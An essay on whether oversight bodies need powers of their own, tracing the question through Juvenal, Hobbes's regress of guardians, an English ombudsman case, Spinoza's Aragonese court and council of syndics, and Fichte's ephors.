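# Who checks the checkers: whether oversight bodies need powers of their own

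## What it means to check an oversight body

The question "who guards the guardians?" comes from the sixth satire of Juvenal, a Roman poet of the first and second centuries. It now refers to a general problem with oversight bodies, which are institutions whose task is to watch others who hold power and call them to account. Examples include ombudsmen, audit offices, inspectors general, and some of the boards and institutes that watch companies building artificial intelligence. The overseen party is the government, official, company or state that such a body watches.

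Juvenal's own point was narrower and coarser. A husband's friends tell him to lock the door and keep his wife indoors, and the poet replies that she will simply begin with the guards. In a longer version of the passage, from a manuscript that an Oxford undergraduate found in 1899, the guards keep quiet in return for sex, and can then hardly inform on her. Scholars still dispute whether Juvenal wrote those lines. The guards fail because the person they watch has something they want. This is now called capture, where an oversight body serves the interests of those it should be watching. The problem of an endless chain of guardians, which Juvenal doesn't raise here, had come up some five centuries earlier in Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon remarks that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Socrates relies on the guardians' education.

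Checking an oversight body can refer to two questions. Does the body need power over those it watches, or is it enough to observe and report? And who can check the body if its members become lazy, partisan or corrupt? The second question matters more if the body has such power, but even a weak body may have no one able to correct it, and a powerful one may be subject to a court that can overturn its decisions. Second-order oversight is oversight of an oversight body, by a court or by anyone else.

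### Answerability and sanction

Answerability is the duty to give information and reasons to someone entitled to ask for them. A sanction is a consequence that an oversight body can impose, such as a fine, a veto, a dismissal or a prosecution. The political scientist Andreas Schedler defined accountability in 1999 as a combination of the two. An oversight body can easily be entitled to answers without being able to impose sanctions.

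The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints against councils in England, is an everyday example. It can recommend that a council apologise, pay or change its practices, but it cannot order the council to do so. Councils usually agree. In the case described in the ombudsman's *Resident left feeling unsafe after council ignored neighbour complaints*, Enfield council accepted that it had failed a tenant and agreed to pay him £500. Leicester City Council, however, kept two homeless families in bed and breakfast accommodation for longer than the law allows, and refused to pay the £3,525 that the ombudsman recommended for one and the £1,750 for the other. The ombudsman could then only issue a further report, which a council must consider at a high decision-making level and answer formally. This made Leicester answerable to the ombudsman, because it had to respond,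 but it could still refuse to pay. In the second case, it had already received both a report and a further report without paying. In March 2026, when a further report on the first case was about to be published, the council agreed to pay in both cases, according to the ombudsman's *Families due to receive long-overdue remedies after Leicester City Council reverses refusal*.

So the ombudsman got its way without a sanction, as it nearly always does. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (2025) put councils' compliance with its recommendations at 99.7% in its annual review for 2024–25. But a year earlier, *Councils compounding residents' concerns by failing to deliver improvements on time* (2024) reported that nearly 60% of the authorities that owed a remedy had complied late at least once. The compliance rate also gives little idea of how councils would treat an expensive demand,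 because the sums are small and a body that cannot compel anyone has some reason to ask for what it expects to get. The ombudsman called the £3,525 symbolic and says that it does not punish councils. It will stop recommending symbolic payments in cases lodged from the new year, according to Peters (2026) in *Ombudsman to stop symbolic payouts in council complaint cases*.

Other institutions mainly demand answers or mainly punish. Fernandez Torne (2017) cites two of Schedler's examples. The truth commissions of Chile and South Africa made people answer for crimes, but their only punishment was public exposure, which is rather soft. Elections are the reverse, since voters can remove a politician however fully he has explained himself. Similarly, Fox (2022) points out in *Accountability Keywords* that a criminal defendant may decline to testify and still go to prison.

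Scholars disagree about whether answerability alone counts as accountability. Schedler, quoted by Fox, holds that there is no accountability without some punishment for proven abuses. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, takes a similar but looser position. He describes a relationship in three stages: an actor informs a forum about its conduct, the forum questions the actor, and the forum passes judgement. He argues that the possibility of sanctions, even if no one ever imposes them, distinguishes this relationship from merely providing information. But he replaces the word "sanction" in his definition with the phrase "may face consequences", partly because the stricter word would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish but can still be very effective in securing redress.

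Someone other than the forum can also impose the consequences. Ombudsmen and many audit offices expose waste and suggest improvements; a parliament may then press the minister, who presses the agency. Outside backing is the force, votes, money or public support that a third party provides to an oversight body in this way. It can make a weak body effective, but only for as long as the third party is willing to provide it.

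### The powers a body may hold

The table ranks the powers of oversight bodies from weakest to strongest. A power ranks higher the less it relies on the goodwill of the party being overseen. Every power still depends on something else, which the last column lists.

| Power | What the body can do | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Demand documents, enter premises, question officials | Honest records and an open door |
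| Publication | Put its findings before the public or a parliament | Readers with the means and the will to act |
| Delay or veto | Hold up or block a decision before it takes effect | An overseen party that treats a blocked decision as blocked |
| Binding orders and penalties | Order a change, impose a fine, dismiss, prosecute | Courts, police or officials who carry the order out |
| Armed force | Compel obedience directly | The loyalty of those who carry the arms |

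The largest step is from publication to delay, because the first two powers let a body find fault and ask for repair, while the third lets it stop something from happening. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw a related distinction between oversight and control. Following the management literature, they define control as the capacity to initiate, constrain or terminate action, and oversight as monitoring what others do without doing it oneself. They conclude that oversight meant to prevent failures ultimately requires control, because somebody has to be able to act on the warning. How much power a body needs therefore depends partly on the harm. A council can compensate a family for months in the wrong accommodation, but a truthful report afterwards is much less useful when nobody can undo the damage.

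The order is only rough. Publicity can hurt more than a fine, especially a fine paid from public funds. Bovens cites Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism and corruption. She had to appear before two courts, but he also counts the ruin of her public image and career among the consequences. A statutory power is also of little use to a body that lacks the staff, lawyers or will to use it. In *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, Papadopoulos (2023) quotes the political scientist Olsen, who defines accountability to include building the capability to sanction as well as applying it.

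Security of tenure and budget means the rules that keep the overseen party from dismissing or defunding its overseers: fixed terms, removal only for stated causes and by someone else's decision, and funding that does not pass through the overseen party. These rules do not belong on this scale because they give a body no way to act on anyone. They protect every power in the table, since a government that can sack an inspector does not need to contest his subpoenas or fines one by one. Leicester could refuse to pay, but it could not remove the ombudsman, who presents annual accounts to Parliament and not to the councils.

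Any of these powers is an independent power of resistance only if the body can use it against another party and that party cannot take it away. Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher, described the opposite case in *Leviathan* (1651). In the chapter *Of Civil Laws* he argues that a sovereign, meaning the person or assembly with supreme power in a state, is not subject to the law, because he can repeal the laws that trouble him whenever he pleases. If an overseen party can remove a check in the same way, the check lasts only as long as that party tolerates it.

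### Hobbes's regress

Someone might try to repair this by actually binding the sovereign. Hobbes responds to that attempt in chapter 29, *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*, which lists the defects and opinions that destroy states. The fourth opinion on his list is that the holder of sovereign power is subject to the civil laws. He refutes it in a few lines, which contain four steps.

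1. The sovereign makes the laws, so to be subject to the laws is to be subject to the sovereign. A sovereign who is subject only to himself is free.
2. To bind him, one must therefore set the laws above him. But this also sets a judge above him, with a power to punish him.
3. Whoever can judge and punish the sovereign is the real sovereign. The attempt has produced a new sovereign in place of the old one.
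4. The same reason that called for a judge over the first sovereign calls for one over the second. There must be a third to punish the second, "and so continually without end".

Hobbes concludes that the opinion leads to the confusion and dissolution of the state, and that one must stop at the first step, with a sovereign whom no one can punish. The general form of the argument, in which every guardian needs another guardian, without end, is called the regress of guardians. Immanuel Kant later used a version of it against one design for an oversight body.

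The third step is the weak point. A court that can fine a government cannot for that reason levy taxes, command the army or make law, and it is not obvious why the power to judge someone in one matter should make the judge supreme in all matters. Hobbes needs the further premise, sixth on his list, that sovereign power cannot be divided because "powers divided mutually destroy each other". That premise completes the argument for the regress, but without it the judge may be superior in one respect and inferior in another, so the regress need not continue.

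The regress argument also applies less strongly to many oversight bodies, because a state stands above both them and the party they oversee. The Charity Commission, itself a regulator, sought a judicial review of two investigations by an ombudsman, and the High Court refused permission in March 2026, according to the same news page of the national ombudsmen. The court settled the matter without anyone first having to appoint a body to check the court. The argument applies in full when the overseen party is the government itself, which may control the courts, the police and the budget on which everyone else relies.

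There are two usual ways to end the chain of guardians. One is to have the bodies check one another, so that each has a guardian and none is supreme. James Madison favoured this for the United States. Hobbes knew the idea as mixed monarchy and rejected it. He thought that if one party raised the money, another commanded, and laws needed the consent of both and of a third, the result would be three factions and no government, short of money and at risk of civil war. The other way is to let the public judge the last guardian, with no guardian over the public. This is usually done through elections, which are limited, as Schedler noticed, because voters can punish without hearing reasons and can also decline to punish when the reasons are damning.

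### The case for power and the case against it

If an oversight body cannot impose consequences for refusal, the party it oversees will comply when compliance is easy and refuse when it is burdensome, so the body will fail in exactly the cases it was set up to handle. The underlying idea comes from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who held that right extends only as far as power. On this view, if no one can enforce a duty to answer, answering is voluntary.

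The evidence is less one-sided than the reasoning. *Social Accountability and the Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2022) reviewed 35 cases in which social or formal sanctions might have changed how those in authority behaved. It found plenty of theory in favour of sanctions but limited empirical evidence that they were the key, and it challenges the view that harder sanctions are necessary. But four of the five mechanisms it identified in the cases were actual punishment, the threat of formal punishment, the threat of punishment by another public agency, and lawsuits or legal investigations. Only the fifth, "naming and shaming" by civil society and the media, is described without mention of a legal or formal threat. The review therefore counts against the belief that harsher sanctions work better, but gives much less support to the belief that an oversight body can do without any power to back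 it up, whether its own or someone else's.

One argument against giving oversight bodies powers of their own is that their capture then does more harm. A party that captures its overseer removes a source of public criticism and perhaps gives the public some false reassurance, but if the overseer can veto, fine or prosecute, the party can also turn those powers on its rivals. Even without capture, officials who can block a government's decisions may do so for their own ends or out of bad judgement, without having to govern in its place. Security of tenure makes these problems harder to correct, because a rule that stops the government from dismissing an honest inspector will usually protect a dishonest one too.

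## Spinoza on the court of Aragon and the council of syndics

In the *Political Treatise*, unfinished when he died in 1677, Spinoza describes two bodies meant to hold rulers to the law. One was a court in the kingdom of Aragon, in what is now north-eastern Spain, that could overrule the king. The other was his own invention, a council of elderly officials, called syndics, for a republic governed by an elite. *Spinoza's Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says he wrote the book in the aftermath of 1672, when France invaded the Dutch Republic and a mob killed Johan de Witt, a republican statesman whom Spinoza admired. Spinoza blamed the republic's sudden fall on a defective constitution and on having too few rulers to govern the people or overcome powerful opponents.

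### Right extends only as far as power

Spinoza's premise is that a person has exactly as much right as he has power. His argument starts from God, whom he identifies with nature. A natural thing needs the same power to stay in existence as it needed to come into existence. Nothing in its own definition guarantees that it exists, so that power must be God's. God has a right over everything, and his right is his power. Each natural thing therefore has as much right as it has power to exist and act, and this includes people, whether they act wisely or foolishly. In an earlier book, Spinoza gave the example of big fish, which eat small ones by sovereign natural right.

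When Spinoza says that someone acts by right, he means only that no standard outside nature forbids the act. Whether the person acts well is a separate question, and Spinoza himself distinguishes governing by right from governing in the best way. His view resembles the doctrine that might makes right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this label is misleading if anyone takes it as moral approval.

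Hobbes thought that people could hand over their natural right by an agreement that then bound them. Spinoza thought that nobody ever hands it over, as he explained in a letter to his friend Jarig Jelles. On this view, a sovereign has right over a subject only in proportion to how far the sovereign's power exceeds the subject's. A ruler who provokes enough people to conspire against him therefore loses some of his right, whatever the constitution's terms.

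Spinoza's short passage about promises is the important one for oversight bodies. In his view, someone who promises not to do something but keeps the power to cancel the promise has given only words, and the promise holds only as long as he wants it to. A king who swears to obey a court he can still close is as free as Hobbes's sovereign, who can repeal any law that troubles him.

Not every overseer needs soldiers. Spinoza lists four ways of having another person in one's power: tying him up, taking away his weapons and means of escape, making him afraid, and binding him by benefits so that he prefers to please his benefactor. The last two work on the mind, without any force being present. A body with nothing but a good reputation can have power in this sense if officials fear its criticism or hope for its approval. English councils that pay what the ombudsman recommends are presumably in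 the ombudsman's power to that extent. But Spinoza adds that this kind of hold ends as soon as the fear or hope does.

The premise has a weakness: we can tell whether a court had the power to prevail over a king only after it has won or lost, so nobody could use the premise to predict which court will prevail. The practical content comes from Spinoza's rule, stated in his first chapter, that a state is unstable if its safety depends on anyone's good faith. Its affairs must therefore be arranged so that those who run them cannot be led to act badly, whether they follow reason or passion. The two examples are best read as attempts to apply that rule.

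### The Justice of Aragon

The story of Aragon comes near the end of Spinoza's discussion of monarchy. After throwing off the rule of the Moors, he says, the Aragonese decided to choose a king but could not agree on the conditions, so they asked the pope. The pope scolded them for wanting a king at all. If they insisted, he advised, they should first settle fair customs and create a supreme council that could confront the king, as the ephors did in Sparta. (Fichte later took the name of these Spartan magistrates for an oversight body of his own.)

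The Aragonese followed the advice. They set up a council called the Seventeen, whose president was called the Justice. Its members were chosen by lot and served for life. The council could review and annul any judgment against any citizen, including one made by the king, and any citizen could summon the king before it. At one time it could also depose the king and elect another.

Many years later King Peter, known as the Dagger, persuaded the Aragonese to give up the right to depose kings. Spinoza says Peter used solicitations, bribes and promises. But in exchange his subjects kept the right to take up arms against anyone who tried to enter the kingdom by force to their harm, even the king or his heir.

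Spinoza says that this bargain corrected the old right rather than abolishing it. He reasons that a king cannot lose his power through civil law, because he gives that law its force. Subjects can remove him only by meeting his force with their own, which is an act of war. A council's formal power to depose a king was therefore always a claim that somebody would have to fight for, and the new arrangement made it explicit that the subjects would do the fighting.

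According to Spinoza, the arrangement lasted for an incredibly long time. It survived the accession of Ferdinand, later called the Catholic, through whom Aragon came to share a king with its larger neighbour Castile. The Castilians resented the freedom of the Aragonese and urged Ferdinand to end it. He refused, saying that he had sworn an oath and that his kingdom would be more stable as long as neither the king nor his subjects outweighed the other. If one side became stronger, the weaker would try to regain its equality and take revenge, until one of them fell. This is nearly the reverse of Hobbes's view that divided powers destroy each other, since Ferdinand thought the danger lay in the powers being unequal. Spinoza admired the speech, but he also attributed Ferdinand's restraint to the fact that the king was not yet used to absolute rule and did not dare to try anything.

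After Ferdinand, the Aragonese kept their liberties by the favour of kings who had become too strong for them, until Philip II crushed them. His successor, Philip III, appeared to restore everything, but Spinoza says that by his own time they had only "specious words of freedom and empty rituals". In his account, the important change came well before Philip II's attack. The court kept the same legal powers after Ferdinand, but the kings could now override it whenever they liked, and for several decades they happened not to want to.

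### Where the story goes wrong

Israel (2018), in *King Philip II of Spain as a symbol of ‘Tyranny’*, identifies Spinoza's source on Aragon as the writings of Antonio Pérez, a copy of which Spinoza owned when he died. Pérez had been Philip II's secretary of state for twelve years. He fell from favour in 1579 over the murder of a courtier, in which the king was complicit, spent eleven years in custody, and escaped to Zaragoza, the Aragonese capital. Being Aragonese, he claimed the protection of the kingdom's historic privileges. He was therefore not a neutral source on Aragon's courts, since he had needed them to protect him from the king.

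Israel notes that Pérez tended to exaggerate Philip's wickedness and his own importance, and that this did little to reduce Spinoza's approval of him. That exaggeration shows in Spinoza's remark that Philip oppressed the Aragonese as cruelly as he did the Dutch. In Israel's account, the revolt was short and largely confined to Zaragoza. The king's army entered the city on 12 November 1591, several dissident nobles were executed, and in June 1592 a frightened parliament accepted wide-ranging changes to Aragon's laws. This was harsh, but the Dutch had suffered a reign of terror from 1567 to 1573.

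The older parts of the story are less reliable still. The scene with the pope is one of the legends the Aragonese told about the origin of their laws. The king appointed the Justice without a lottery, though by the fifteenth century the king could no longer dismiss him at will. The Seventeen were a separate panel, drawn by lot, that heard complaints against the Justice's court, and they did not sit as his council. Aragon thus had a body that oversaw its overseer, which Spinoza leaves out by merging the two. It is unclear whether the mistake was his or came from what he read.

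Spinoza also misdescribes what Peter took away. The right to withdraw obedience from the king belonged to a league of nobles and towns called the Union. Peter ended that right in 1348 after defeating the Union's army at Épila, not mainly through bribery. This correction helps Spinoza's argument more than it hurts it, because it means the right to depose the king lasted only until the king won a battle.

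The end of the story also fits Spinoza's premise, though he leaves out a detail. Israel describes how Philip tried to bypass the Justice's court in May 1591 by seizing Pérez through the Inquisition, the one institution in Aragon that the constitution did not tightly limit. A crowd shouting for liberty freed the prisoner, and when the Inquisition tried again in September, a larger rising freed him a second time. The armed people had twice done what Spinoza says they were for, but this stopped working when the king brought an army from Castile, which owed nothing to Aragon and had no reason to obey its courts. The balance that Ferdinand described had depended on a king of Aragon having only Aragon to draw on. In December Philip had the Justice himself, Juan de Lanuza, beheaded, and the settlement of the following year let the king dismiss future holders of the office.

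### One hundred syndics

Spinoza next asks what could serve the same purpose in a state with no king. In his eighth chapter, *Of Aristocracy*, the rulers are patricians who choose their own new members and meet as a supreme council, which passes the laws and fills all the offices. He thinks a moderately sized state needs about a hundred first-rate people to govern it. He supposes that one in fifty of the men who seek and obtain office will be first-rate, so there must be at least 5,000 patricians.

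He then uses the ratio of one to fifty twice more. He wants at least one patrician for every fifty commoners, the people outside the ruling class, so 5,000 patricians could govern up to 250,000 commoners. He also wants one syndic for every fifty patricians, or 100 syndics in all, because the syndics must control the patricians much as the patricians control everyone else.

The patricians need controlling because laws are hard to enforce among equals. If only patricians can punish a patrician, the people who enforce the law are also the people who can break it. Each would have to punish his colleagues so that fear of the same punishment would restrain his own desires, which *Of Aristocracy* calls a great absurdity. A patrician who may later want to bend a rule has good reason to be lenient with a colleague who has bent it.

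Spinoza puts a council of syndics in charge of enforcing the constitution, rather than a single person like the doge of Venice or Genoa. Anyone who has to discipline powerful men needs enough power to do it safely, and he argues that one man with that much power would stand so far above the rest that the republic would be on its way to becoming a monarchy. The syndics are subordinate to the supreme council, and their only task is to see that the other councils and the ministers keep to the constitution. They can summon any minister who has broken the laws of his office, try him and condemn him.

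Syndics serve for life. If they served for a term and could then take other offices, they would be judging the people they hoped to join. Spinoza thinks lifelong power makes people arrogant, so he requires syndics to be at least sixty and to have served in the senate, the body of 400 that runs daily business. He later adds that men of this age prefer what is familiar and safe. He does not discuss the drawback that every syndic would be watching a senate he had served in, among people he knew. Old friendships could still affect his judgment, even though the ban on further office removes the hope of reward.

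Spinoza thought that people defend another person's cause only in the hope of advancing their own, so he gave the syndics no salary and instead tied their income to what he wanted them to watch.

| Source of income | Who pays | What the syndics gain by watching |
|---|---|---|
| A small coin each year, say a quarter of an ounce of silver | Every householder | The size of the population, and so whether there are enough patricians |
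| A large fee on election, say 20 or 25 pounds of silver | Each new patrician | The admission of new members |
| Fines for missing meetings | Absent patricians | Attendance at the supreme council |
| A share of fines and confiscated goods, for the syndics on daily duty only | Ministers whom the syndics condemn | Misconduct in office |

The householders' coin would bring in 25,000 ounces of silver a year for every 100,000 householders, or 250 ounces for each syndic. It would also give the syndics a secure budget in the sense defined earlier, because the money would come directly from the population and the senate would have no opportunity to withhold it.

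The fourth source is more doubtful. Spinoza had complained, in writing about monarchy, that trials depend on how rich the accused is when confiscated goods go to the king. A syndic who keeps part of what he confiscates has the same temptation. The procedure gives some protection, though Spinoza does not point this out. Only the syndics on daily duty, a president and ten or more others, share in the fines. They bring the case, but the whole council decides it by secret ballot, so as few as eleven of the hundred voters stand to profit.

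### What the syndics could do

In *Of Aristocracy*, the syndics sit in the supreme council in the place of honour, without a vote. Some also sit in the senate, again without a vote, to see whether it follows its own rules. But they alone have the right to summon the supreme council and to propose what it will discuss, and they can call it early if they think delay is dangerous.

The rule against voting has two exceptions. First, the syndics must agree before the supreme council can repeal an ordinary law or pass a new one, which amounts to a veto over legislation. Three-quarters or four-fifths of the council must then approve the change. Second, when the senate is so undecided that doubtful votes outnumber the others on every proposal, the syndics join it and vote, with only yes and no allowed. The most basic laws, such as those on the number of patricians and the length of a general's command,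 do not come up for a vote, since anyone who proposes changing them commits treason and must die.

The syndics also have ample access to information. They hear the commons' complaints and secret accusations against ministers, and the treasurers must submit their accounts to them as well as to the senate. They are also to command part of the army, so that they can work in safety. They hold almost every kind of power that an oversight body may have, from access to information to armed force.

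The syndics' control of the agenda deserves more suspicion than Spinoza gives it. He worries that the consuls, a small committee that prepares business for the senate, could keep the senate busy with trivial matters and hold back important ones, so he limits them to two or three months in office. The syndics could do the same to the supreme council, and they serve for life. It helps that the daily president and his panel change every six months, but they all come from the same hundred syndics.

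### Who checks the syndics

Spinoza distributes the checks among existing bodies instead of setting a second council over the first. This avoids Hobbes's regress, which Spinoza never mentions. *Of Aristocracy* contains three such checks.

The supreme council elects the syndics and appoints the president and the panel who sit each day. These daily members are the most powerful of the hundred because they receive the accusations and convene the rest. They serve for six months and cannot serve again until three or four years have passed. Although the council cannot vote a syndic out of his seat, it can leave him off the daily panel.

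The judges can punish syndics who break the law, just as they can punish senators or anyone else. The syndics can investigate the judges' conduct, reverse their unlawful sentences and punish those who show partiality. Spinoza says that fear of the syndics will keep judges from giving unfair or absurd verdicts. He does not consider that the same fear might keep a judge from convicting a syndic. The judges are more exposed, because some of them retire each year while the syndics stay in office, and the syndics have soldiers. A judge near the end of his term might well drop a case against a syndic if he knew that the syndics could examine his record.

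The third check guards against neglect, since an oversight body can decline without being attacked if nobody replaces the members who die. Spinoza therefore requires each ordinary meeting of the supreme council to begin with the question of whether the syndics are at full strength. If the syndics fail to raise it, the president of the senate must do so and demand an explanation from the president of the syndics. If the president of the senate is also silent, the duty passes to the president of the supreme court, and after him to any patrician, who may then demand an explanation from all three presidents. The rule covers only this one question, but unlike the other checks, it gives specific people a duty to notice when an overseer is failing to act. One could extend it to other kinds of neglect, though Spinoza does not.

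All three checks are in the hands of patricians. The syndics seem well equipped to protect the constitution against any minister, faction or individual, but they are much less able to resist the supreme council as a whole. If 4,500 patricians agreed to stop filling vacancies among the syndics, or to hold an illegal vote, a hundred elderly syndics with a detachment of soldiers could not prevent it, and by Spinoza's own premise they would then have no right to. He answers that so many people will not agree on a crime, because evil passions pull men in different directions and a large council can act with one mind only when its aims are honourable, or at least look so. That last qualification weakens his answer, since a good deal of oppression has looked honourable to the people who practised it.

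### The Roman dictator and the tribunes

Spinoza returns to the syndics in his tenth chapter, where he asks what destroys aristocracies. He starts from Machiavelli's remark that a state, like a human body, takes in something every day that sooner or later needs treatment. The state must occasionally return to its founding principle. Spinoza says the first remedy people thought of was to appoint a dictator for a few months every few years, with supreme authority to investigate and punish senators and officials.

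Spinoza agrees that everyone, rulers included, should fear punishment. But a dictator's power is absolute, so good men fear him as much as bad ones do. A fixed date for the appointment does not help, because every ambitious man would compete for the post, and in peacetime the richest would probably get it. If there is no fixed date, as was usual at Rome, people may put off the appointment until it is too late. In either case the republic becomes a monarchy for a few months and may not be able to change back.

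In Spinoza's image, the state needs a dictator's sword that is permanent and terrifies only the wicked, but leaves the form of the state intact. He thinks the syndics achieve this. They are always in session, so nobody has to decide when to call them. Their number keeps them from dividing the state among themselves or agreeing on a crime, and gives them the courage to accuse a powerful man. They vote in secret, and the whole council pronounces the sentence, so the condemned man does not know whom to hate.

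Against this he raises the tribunes, who defended the common people of Rome. They too were always at work, yet they could not suppress the power of a Scipio, a member of one of Rome's most powerful families. Spinoza gives three reasons. They had to refer their proposals to the senate for a decision. The senate could outmanoeuvre them by getting the people to support whichever tribune the senators feared least. And their authority against the patricians depended on popular support, so when they appealed to the people they seemed to be starting a revolt.

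The third reason is that a tribune depended on outside backing, which he could use only by bringing a crowd into the street, and that made him look like the danger, whereas a syndic who summons a minister is merely carrying out his office. But the difference is smaller than Spinoza suggests. In *Of Aristocracy* he expects the patricians to hate the syndics and the commons to love them, and he relies on the syndics' wish for applause to make them punish corrupt judges. Like the tribunes, they are to act with popular approval in mind, although they never have to call out a crowd. If a minister refused their summons and a large part of the patricians took his side, the syndics would have to decide whether to turn to the commons and risk looking like the danger themselves, as the tribunes did.

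Spinoza admits that although the syndics can stop people from breaking the laws and profiting by it, they cannot stop the vices that come with long peace, when men grow soft and lazy and compete in luxury instead of excellence. He says laws against extravagance do not work either, because everyone laughs at a law they can break without hurting anybody. He would rather make use of the vices, with a law that expels patricians who have borrowed more than they can repay, so that greedy men will at least take care of their money. A state can thus decay while every official obeys the rules, leaving an oversight body with nobody to summon.

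### Commanding soldiers without paying them

One reason Spinoza gives for trusting the syndics is that they do not pay the armed forces, though an earlier rule puts part of the army under their orders. The two statements do not strictly conflict, since a person can command soldiers whom someone else pays. Together they suggest that Spinoza deliberately separated command from pay.

Other provisions in *Of Aristocracy* also limit the syndics' power. The senate confers military commissions, and it collects and spends the taxes. No senator or former senator may hold a military post. A general holds command only in wartime, for a year at most, and never again. The syndics have a guard, but its stated purpose is their own security. Spinoza appears to have wanted them to be able to bring a minister to trial without his friends breaking up the court, but not to do much more than that.

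Spinoza's list of the four ways to hold another person in one's power shows why it matters who pays the soldiers. A soldier who depends on someone for his wages has a constant reason to please him. If the hundred syndics paid their own troops, they would have a private army and could do to the republic what Spinoza feared a single ruler would do.

This division, however, may leave the syndics without an independent power to resist the senate, which they are supposed to watch, because the senate spends the taxes and could stop paying the guard. The syndics could then summon the supreme council and accuse the senators responsible, and their own income might support the guard for some weeks. Spinoza does not discuss such a case. His arrangement probably works against a guilty minister but probably fails in an open conflict between the syndics and the senate, unless the supreme council sides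 with the syndics.

### An armed people or a quiet one

Spinoza seems to give opposite advice about the rest of the population in his two examples. He ends his account of monarchy by saying that a people can keep enough freedom under a king as long as their own power determines the king's power and their support preserves it. He says this was the only rule he followed in designing a monarchy. The Aragonese were free because their kings had reason to fear them.

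Spinoza treats the rulers' fear of the people as a fault to be removed from an aristocracy. The commons should have no vote and give no advice, and the patricians should have as little reason as possible to fear them. The commons should keep only the liberty that the constitution has to allow them, and the patricians will look after it on their behalf. Spinoza disapproves of the rights that the guilds of lower Germany had won for themselves, because these weakened the patricians' hold on the state, though by the standard of his Aragonese example the guilds had done well.

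Spinoza's explanation is that a king and a large council have different defects. A king may be a child, ill, or old, and his will changes from day to day. One person cannot carry the whole burden of governing, so he needs others to advise and restrain him. A council of 5,000 never dies, contains enough able people, and is too divided in its passions to agree on anything very bad. In an aristocracy, the resistance that an armed people offers to a king comes instead from within the ruling class, through the permanent council of syndics.

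This may be enough to protect patricians from one another, but it is less clear why it would protect the commons. Spinoza says that judges drawn only from the patricians would hardly dare to punish other patricians as they deserved, but "would dare everything against the commons" and would daily carry off rich commoners as prey. He thus concedes that the patricians share an interest against everyone else, a few pages after arguing that so large a body cannot unite behind a bad purpose. His main remedy is an appeal to the syndics, so the commons' safety from unjust courts depends heavily on a hundred patricians chosen by other patricians.

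Scholars disagree about how far Spinoza meant the exclusion to go. Justin Steinberg, quoted in *Political Power and Depoliticised Acquiescence* (Field, 2020), finds Spinoza's recommendations "effectively democratic" because they involve the masses in governing and spread political power. The argument for this reading is that exclusion creates resentment, that rulers who consult nobody neglect the interests of those they leave out, and that large assemblies make fewer foolish decisions than small ones. On this reading, Spinoza pushes both monarchies and aristocracies towards wider participation, and the book would have ended with democracy, which he calls completely absolute because the state has least to fear from its own subjects.

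Field thinks this may fit the monarchy but does not fit the aristocracy. Spinoza gives the king a large advisory council because a king alone is inadequate, and he says explicitly that a large patriciate is not. She calls the commons' attitude in his aristocracy depoliticised acquiescence. They accept their exclusion willingly and do not try to influence politics even informally, because they live tolerably well without doing so. She points to Spinoza's account of immigrants who settle in a republic to trade and do not object to having no share in government as long as they can do business in safety. The commons in his aristocracy may buy land, receive pay for military service, and have freedom of religion and opinion. Field counts the syndics among these benefits, since they defend the commons against unjust judgments and so remove a reason for discontent.

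The eighth chapter mostly supports Field. Spinoza says more than once that the commons should neither vote nor advise, and he names their exclusion as one of his main aims. But some details count against Field. The ratio of one patrician to fifty commoners is only a minimum, and Spinoza says that the patricians could outnumber everyone else without the state ceasing to be an aristocracy. The fee on each new patrician gives the syndics a financial interest in enlarging the ruling class, although they cannot vote anyone into it. The commons can also start the prosecution of a minister by accusing him, in secret if they wish, so they have some influence on government even though others decide the case.

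The passage on neighbouring cities perhaps best reconciles the two readings. *Of Aristocracy* requires that these cities have citizenship, with twenty, thirty or forty of their people among the patricians and one as a syndic for life, unless they are so weak that the capital can openly disregard them. Spinoza extends participation to those who could resist and would therefore be dangerous to leave out, as his premise about right would lead one to expect. He excludes the commons because he assumes that they can be kept content without participating.

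Much depends on that assumption. The Aragonese had a court and the means to fight for it, and twice a crowd protected a man from the king when the court could not. The commons in the aristocracy would have only the syndics. Many commoners would be trained soldiers, since Spinoza thought it foolish to keep subjects out of the army, but they would serve under patrician generals and for patrician pay. If the syndics came to sympathise with the patricians, the commons could still refuse to cooperate, and Field stresses that for Spinoza no people ever loses that power completely. But they would have to discover it for themselves, in a state designed to give them no practice in using it.

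## Fichte's ephors and Kant's objection

The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, in *Science of Rights* (1796–97, now better known as *Foundations of Natural Right*), gave his overseers one power and no soldiers, whereas Spinoza had given his syndics a court, a guard and an income of their own. Fichte called the overseers ephors, after the Spartan magistrates, and their body the ephorate. They take no part in governing and can only suspend the whole government at once and call the people together to judge it. Immanuel Kant had argued three years earlier that no constitution could contain a lawful power to resist the highest authority. G. W. F. Hegel later argued that the ephorate could not work, and Fichte withdrew the proposal in 1812.

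### Why the government needs an accuser

Fichte builds his state on distrust. Each citizen must be certain that nobody will violate his rights, and he cannot be certain if the people enforce the law themselves, because they would be judging their own conduct. Fichte expects such a people to tolerate abuses for years and then turn on whoever happens to be in court when its patience runs out. The people must therefore give power to a government, of one person or several, and hold it responsible for what it does. He calls an unaccountable government a despotism.

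Fichte sees little point in the usual separation of powers. If the executive must carry out whatever the judges decide, it has no independent power, and if it may refuse, it is itself the highest judge. So he leaves lawmaking, judging and enforcement with the government, allows no appeal from its decisions, and separates only the power to hold it to account.

For Fichte, only the people can judge the government, but until they assemble they are just many private persons, and the government's will counts as theirs. A citizen who summons them sets his private will against the common will, which makes him a rebel. The government is unlikely to summon its own judge. The constitution must therefore say in advance when the people are to meet. Fixed dates might suit a small state, but frequent meetings would lose their dignity, and parties would have time to prepare for them. Fichte wants the people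 to meet only when necessary, so someone other than the government or the injured citizen has to decide when that is.

### The ephors and the interdict

The people elect the ephors directly. Nobody may apply for the post, and Fichte hopes that having to look for candidates will teach people to notice their wise and experienced men. The outgoing ephors organise the election, but the rules must keep them from controlling it because their successors will judge them. Ephors serve a limited term, whereas Fichte recommends that members of the government serve for life.

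Several rules protect the ephors. Anyone who attacks or threatens them commits high treason, and a government that threatens them has in effect declared that the law no longer holds. They must keep no social ties with the government, and they must be very well paid. Fichte does not say what fund their pay comes from. Since the government decides what each citizen contributes, the ephors' budget looks less secure than that of the syndics, who collected a coin from every householder.

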